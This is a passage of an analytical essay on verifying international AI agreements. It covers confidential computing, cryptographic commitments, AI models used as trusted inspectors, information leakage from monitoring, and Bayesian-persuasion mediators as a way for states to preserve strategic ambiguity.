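Confidential computing, which some AI chips already support, runs a program in a sealed part of the hardware that the machine's owner can't read. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program, combines it with a random number that a checker has just sent, and signs the result with a secret key. The checker then knows that the agreed program is running and that the signature is not a copy of an old one. A chip could in principle use the same method to attest that a training run had stayed under a threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance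 of AI Compute* (2026) classes this as still needing research and development.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds a second stage on different machines. While a developer trains a model, its hardware issues cryptographic commitments, short strings that identify code and data without revealing them. The developer gives the strings to the other side and keeps the data. Later it brings the data to a neutral data center that both sides built and guard together. If the data produce the same strings, the developer has not swapped in a cleaned-up version. The center then runs the agreed tests and releases only the results.

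The checker can also keep its tests secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who had seen the questions could train the model to pass the test.

Baker and colleagues combine such devices with older methods in six layers. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself.

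| Layer | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Most detailed view of what the chips did | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems |
| Taps on the network between chips | Could fit existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Could fit existing chips | Need separate trusted computers to analyze the readings |
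| Whistleblower programs | Simple and ready now | Depend on how loyal the cheater's staff are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | May not need the other side's consent | Hard for third parties to confirm |

The verification layers that are ready now all rely on people, who can reveal far more than the answer to an agreed question. Mordechai Vanunu did so with photographs he carried out of Dimona. A government that values ambiguity would want the technical layers first, but those are the least developed.

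### What engineers have demonstrated

The best demonstrations so far concern finished models. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot in which the nonprofit worked with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute to run an evaluation inside a sealed Nvidia chip, using an openly available model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a more realistic trial with Google, in which the model was a commercial secret and the questions came from unpublished sets held by the industry group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute.

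These pilots show that a developer and an evaluator can each keep a secret from the other. They do not show how much computation went into a model, and they involved willing partners, not a government trying to defeat the protections. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but says it "might be foolhardy" to assume it would withstand a determined American or Chinese attack.

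*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes a May meeting where researchers discussed the remaining problems. Sealed hardware cannot yet practically train or run the largest models, and its users must trust the company that designed it. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need for that trust by showing mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Until recently, producing one took many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, but the gap has narrowed in the past two years. A checker can also rerun part of a computation and compare the outputs, but identical inputs don't always give identical outputs, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. One group has built a prototype that gets around this problem.

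Devices that would sit outside the chips are mostly still designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would record a data center's traffic for later checking. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that rival states could quickly add to existing data centers. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install such equipment within months, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to reach most of the world's computers.

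They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that a cheater could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### AI models as inspectors

Sealed programs work best when the parties can write the question as a precise calculation. But much of the evidence about AI consists of documents, code and conversations that need interpretation. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI model could read such material for both sides and retain none of it. In one example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. They agree on a model, a question and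 two permitted answers, "first" and "second". Each enters a figure, the model answers, and the system erases everything else.

An inspector of this kind must be competent and honest, keep no memory and release only the agreed answer. Shumailov and colleagues write that engineers can so far only partly achieve each of these properties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the idea to arms control. Thorough tests of a model require direct access to its internals, which no government would give to a rival's experts, but the two governments might build an "evaluations bot" that both trust to run the tests.

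Duddu and He (2026) built a working prototype in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* and found that sealing the model was not enough, because it could repeat or paraphrase secrets in its answers. They trained it to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers, after which little leaked in their tests. But they assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and they leave out attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. A bank and its auditor can probably accept those assumptions, but China could hardly accept an inspection that depended on the honesty of an American chip company.

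An AI inspector could in theory have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report and told Britain's Parliament whether it supported METR's conclusion. But METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, so a yes without reasons would have given Parliament only one more opinion.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley doubts that verification meant to answer one narrow question will reveal only that answer. He wants monitoring to have a property he calls "filterability", which means that the evidence of compliance must be separable from the secrets around it, and that the inspected side must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He does not think a promise from inspectors to ignore what they see is enough. He reports that recent work measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six limited tasks,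 but considers it unproven that anyone could do this for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

The AI that helps a monitor find cheating also helps it draw other conclusions from the same data. Reports that training runs stayed under a threshold could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Outage records could show how reliable a country's computers are. Combined with satellite images and data on electricity use and hiring, the reports could help a rival estimate how fast a country could mobilize. A state also has to consider what future systems will learn from data that its rival stores today.

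Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of these inferences leads a state to share less, its rival becomes less certain and demands more, and those demands increase the fear. Domestic opponents can speed this up. In the test-ban debates, scientists showed that a country might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. The effect was real, but opponents of a ban treated even its least likely version as proof that nobody could verify a treaty. A government that only wanted to keep its rivals guessing could do the same by always demanding slightly more certainty than the instruments can provide.

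Permitted answers can also leak information. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) discusses OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which reviews users' conversations automatically and releases only predefined safety signals. Even limited signals can reveal more than their designers intended, so the paper argues that users should be able to inspect each disclosure. The same right would help an inspected state, but its rival would already have read any excessive disclosure by the time the state found it.

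### When the answer is the secret

Even if engineers solved all of these problems, their devices would remove only the fear of spying. A government that relies on others being unsure what it can do would still refuse them, because even a yes-or-no answer would reveal what it wants to hide. Britain, for example, would have refused a check on whether it could defend France.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and drafts an assessment of whether she is fit for duty. A suitable proof would let her employer check the conclusion without seeing the records. This clearly benefits a healthy employee who values her privacy, but an unfit employee who hoped nobody would find out would lose her job just as if the employer had read the file.

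Even a perfect check cannot help a country far behind in AI show that it is close to the leader, or help a leader that fears sabotage hide its lead. Better cryptography does not help either of them if they must truthfully answer the question that reveals their position.

How much verification reveals depends more on the question it answers than on the technology. Under Daley's agreement, the countries declare their largest training runs, so each learns who is training at the frontier. A cap on training would reveal much less. If no country may train above 100 units of computation, one that has reached 80 and one that has reached 10 can both prove that they comply, and neither learns how far apart they are. A country that is behind could accept this, and so could a leader content to stop at 100. But the cap also gives the leader a new reason to refuse, because it limits what the leader may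 build.

### A mediator that gives a blurred answer

A target can stay silent, reveal the full truth, or give an honest but deliberately vague answer. The attacker in the first worked example gains 4 from attacking an unarmed target and loses 6 from attacking an armed one, so it holds back only if it thinks the chance that a target is armed is at least 0.4. If only 30 targets in 100 are armed and all stay silent, the attacker attacks every one and gains an average of 1 per target. If every target reveals the truth, the attacker spares the 30 armed ones and attacks the other 70, for an average gain of 2.8 per target across all 100.

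Now suppose a trusted mediator inspects the 100 targets and sends the attacker one of two messages about each. It says "hold back" for all 30 armed targets and for 45 of the 70 unarmed ones, chosen at random. It says "unarmed" for the remaining 25. The attacker knows these rules, so when it hears "hold back", it calculates that 30 of 75 such targets are armed, exactly 0.4, and it has nothing to gain by attacking. The mediator has spared 75 of the 100 targets without saying anything false.

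| Per 100 targets, 30 of them armed | Silence | Full disclosure | Mediator shields 45 unarmed | Mediator shields 20 unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed targets spared | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Unarmed targets spared | 0 | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| Attacker's average gain | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) introduces the method with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when she puts the chance of guilt at one half or more. If the investigation fully reveals who is guilty, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that 70% of defendants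 are innocent.

"Bayesian Persuasion" assumes that a prosecutor chooses the method of investigation in advance and reports the outcome honestly. Governments could rarely make a believable promise to do the same, since a potential target would want to suppress the message "unarmed" if the method's random draw produced it. A sealed program in a neutral data center could make the promise believable, because both sides could read the code, including the random draw, before it ran.

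Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor knows no more than the judge when choosing the investigation. A government usually knows whether it is armed, so its willingness to take part might reveal the answer. An armed state is safe whether it discloses fully or relies on the mediator, so the mediator alone gives it no reason to stay silent. If armed states prove their strength separately, the message "hold back" soon covers only unarmed targets and protects none of them. An armed state would prefer ambiguity only if it had a secret to protect, such as the location of its weapons, or feared the reaction to an open declaration.

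If the mediator inspects an unarmed state every year and makes a new random draw each time, the state has a 36% chance of being exposed as unarmed in the first year and a 73% chance within three years. To keep the risk from growing, the mediator would have to draw once and repeat the same answer every year. An AI inspector that keeps no memory between inspections could do this only if the parties gave it a sealed record of the first draw.

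With AI, a rival may instead want to attack the strong. The rival described earlier sabotages any project that it thinks has more than a 20% chance of being on the verge of superintelligence. Suppose that 60 projects in 200 are that close. If all 200 stay silent, the rival attacks every one, because each has a 30% chance of being dangerous. A mediator could protect all 140 harmless projects and 35 of the dangerous ones by sending the rival the same message about each, because only 20% of those 175 projects are dangerous. Few governments would sign an agreement designed to hide more than half of the projects they fear most.

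### Terms that both sides might accept

The original attacker has little reason to sign either. It gains 1.0 with the mediator that shields the most targets, the same as under silence, while full disclosure would give it 2.8. It might accept a mediator that shields only 20 unarmed targets, which would raise its gain to 2.0 and still spare half of all targets, but it will insist on full disclosure if it can.

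The attacker's gain of 2.8 assumes that no targets arm in response to full disclosure. Baliga and Sjöström's argument suggests that some would, because full disclosure leaves every unarmed target open to attack. If the share of armed targets rose from 30% to 75%, the attacker's gain would fall to 1.0. Under the mediator, an unarmed target faces a 36% chance of attack, so it has less reason to arm. An attacker that anticipated these responses might therefore prefer the mediator's blurred answer.

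Reciprocal checks would help if each side were both a possible attacker and a possible target, because a government that gave up some information about its rival would get the same protection for itself. Daley thinks that Washington and Beijing could want to exchange warnings if neither expected a small lead to last. If one expected its lead to become permanent, it would have no reason to take part. So far they have agreed on much less. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September they decided to create a channel for handling AI incidents. Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in control of major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government explained how this would work. Neither side can check whether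 the other is keeping such a pledge, so both can remain as ambiguous as before.

Private disclosure to one party suits a government that mainly fears the public reaction, as the 1969 understanding between Nixon and Meir apparently suited Israel. An AI leader might show a rival that it had no dangerous project under way without announcing this to investors, allies or other rivals. Private disclosure does not help a government that wants to deter the party it would be informing, and it works only as long as that party keeps the secret.

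Delay protects secrets that lose their value with time. A developer can hand over commitment strings now and the data a year later. Harack and colleagues list the length of the delay among the points that states would have to negotiate. But a leader's advantage over its rivals may last only months, and Daley warns that a check comes too late to serve as a warning if it finds a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model. A long delay therefore removes most of the reassurance that verification could offer, while leaving most of the ambiguity in place.

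Governments could also answer in ranges. Power meters give only a coarse picture of what a data center is doing, which the AViD workshop's organizers consider an advantage between rivals. *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a pilot that combined figures from sites in different countries without showing either side the other's raw numbers. The pilot also added random noise and hid any count below five. That much noise, typically about one unit per count, hides individual people in the statistics. A state that wanted to hide how many hundreds of thousands of chips it owned would need errors of many thousands and a limit on the number of questions. A rival that knows only that the total is below a million can narrow it to within about 1,000 chips with ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

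Side payments could compensate the attacker for what it gives up. Moving from full disclosure to the mediator that shields 45 targets lowers its payoff by an average of 1.8 per target. If a target loses 10 when attacked, each target could pay the attacker 3 and the targets' average loss, including the payment, would still fall from 7 to 5.5. The armed targets would refuse, however, because full disclosure already spares them without a payment. If only the unarmed targets paid, the payment would reveal that they were unarmed. States would therefore have to agree on the payment before any of them knew whether it would be armed.

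Other incentives for accepting verification may be easier to arrange. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to whole countries partly because it cannot see how buyers use them. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying the use of exported chips could replace some of these bans. A country that agreed to such checks would reveal more about its computing power and get better chips in return, while American companies would gain customers. This bargain would appeal most to a country that needed the chips more than it needed its rivals to overestimate how many it had.
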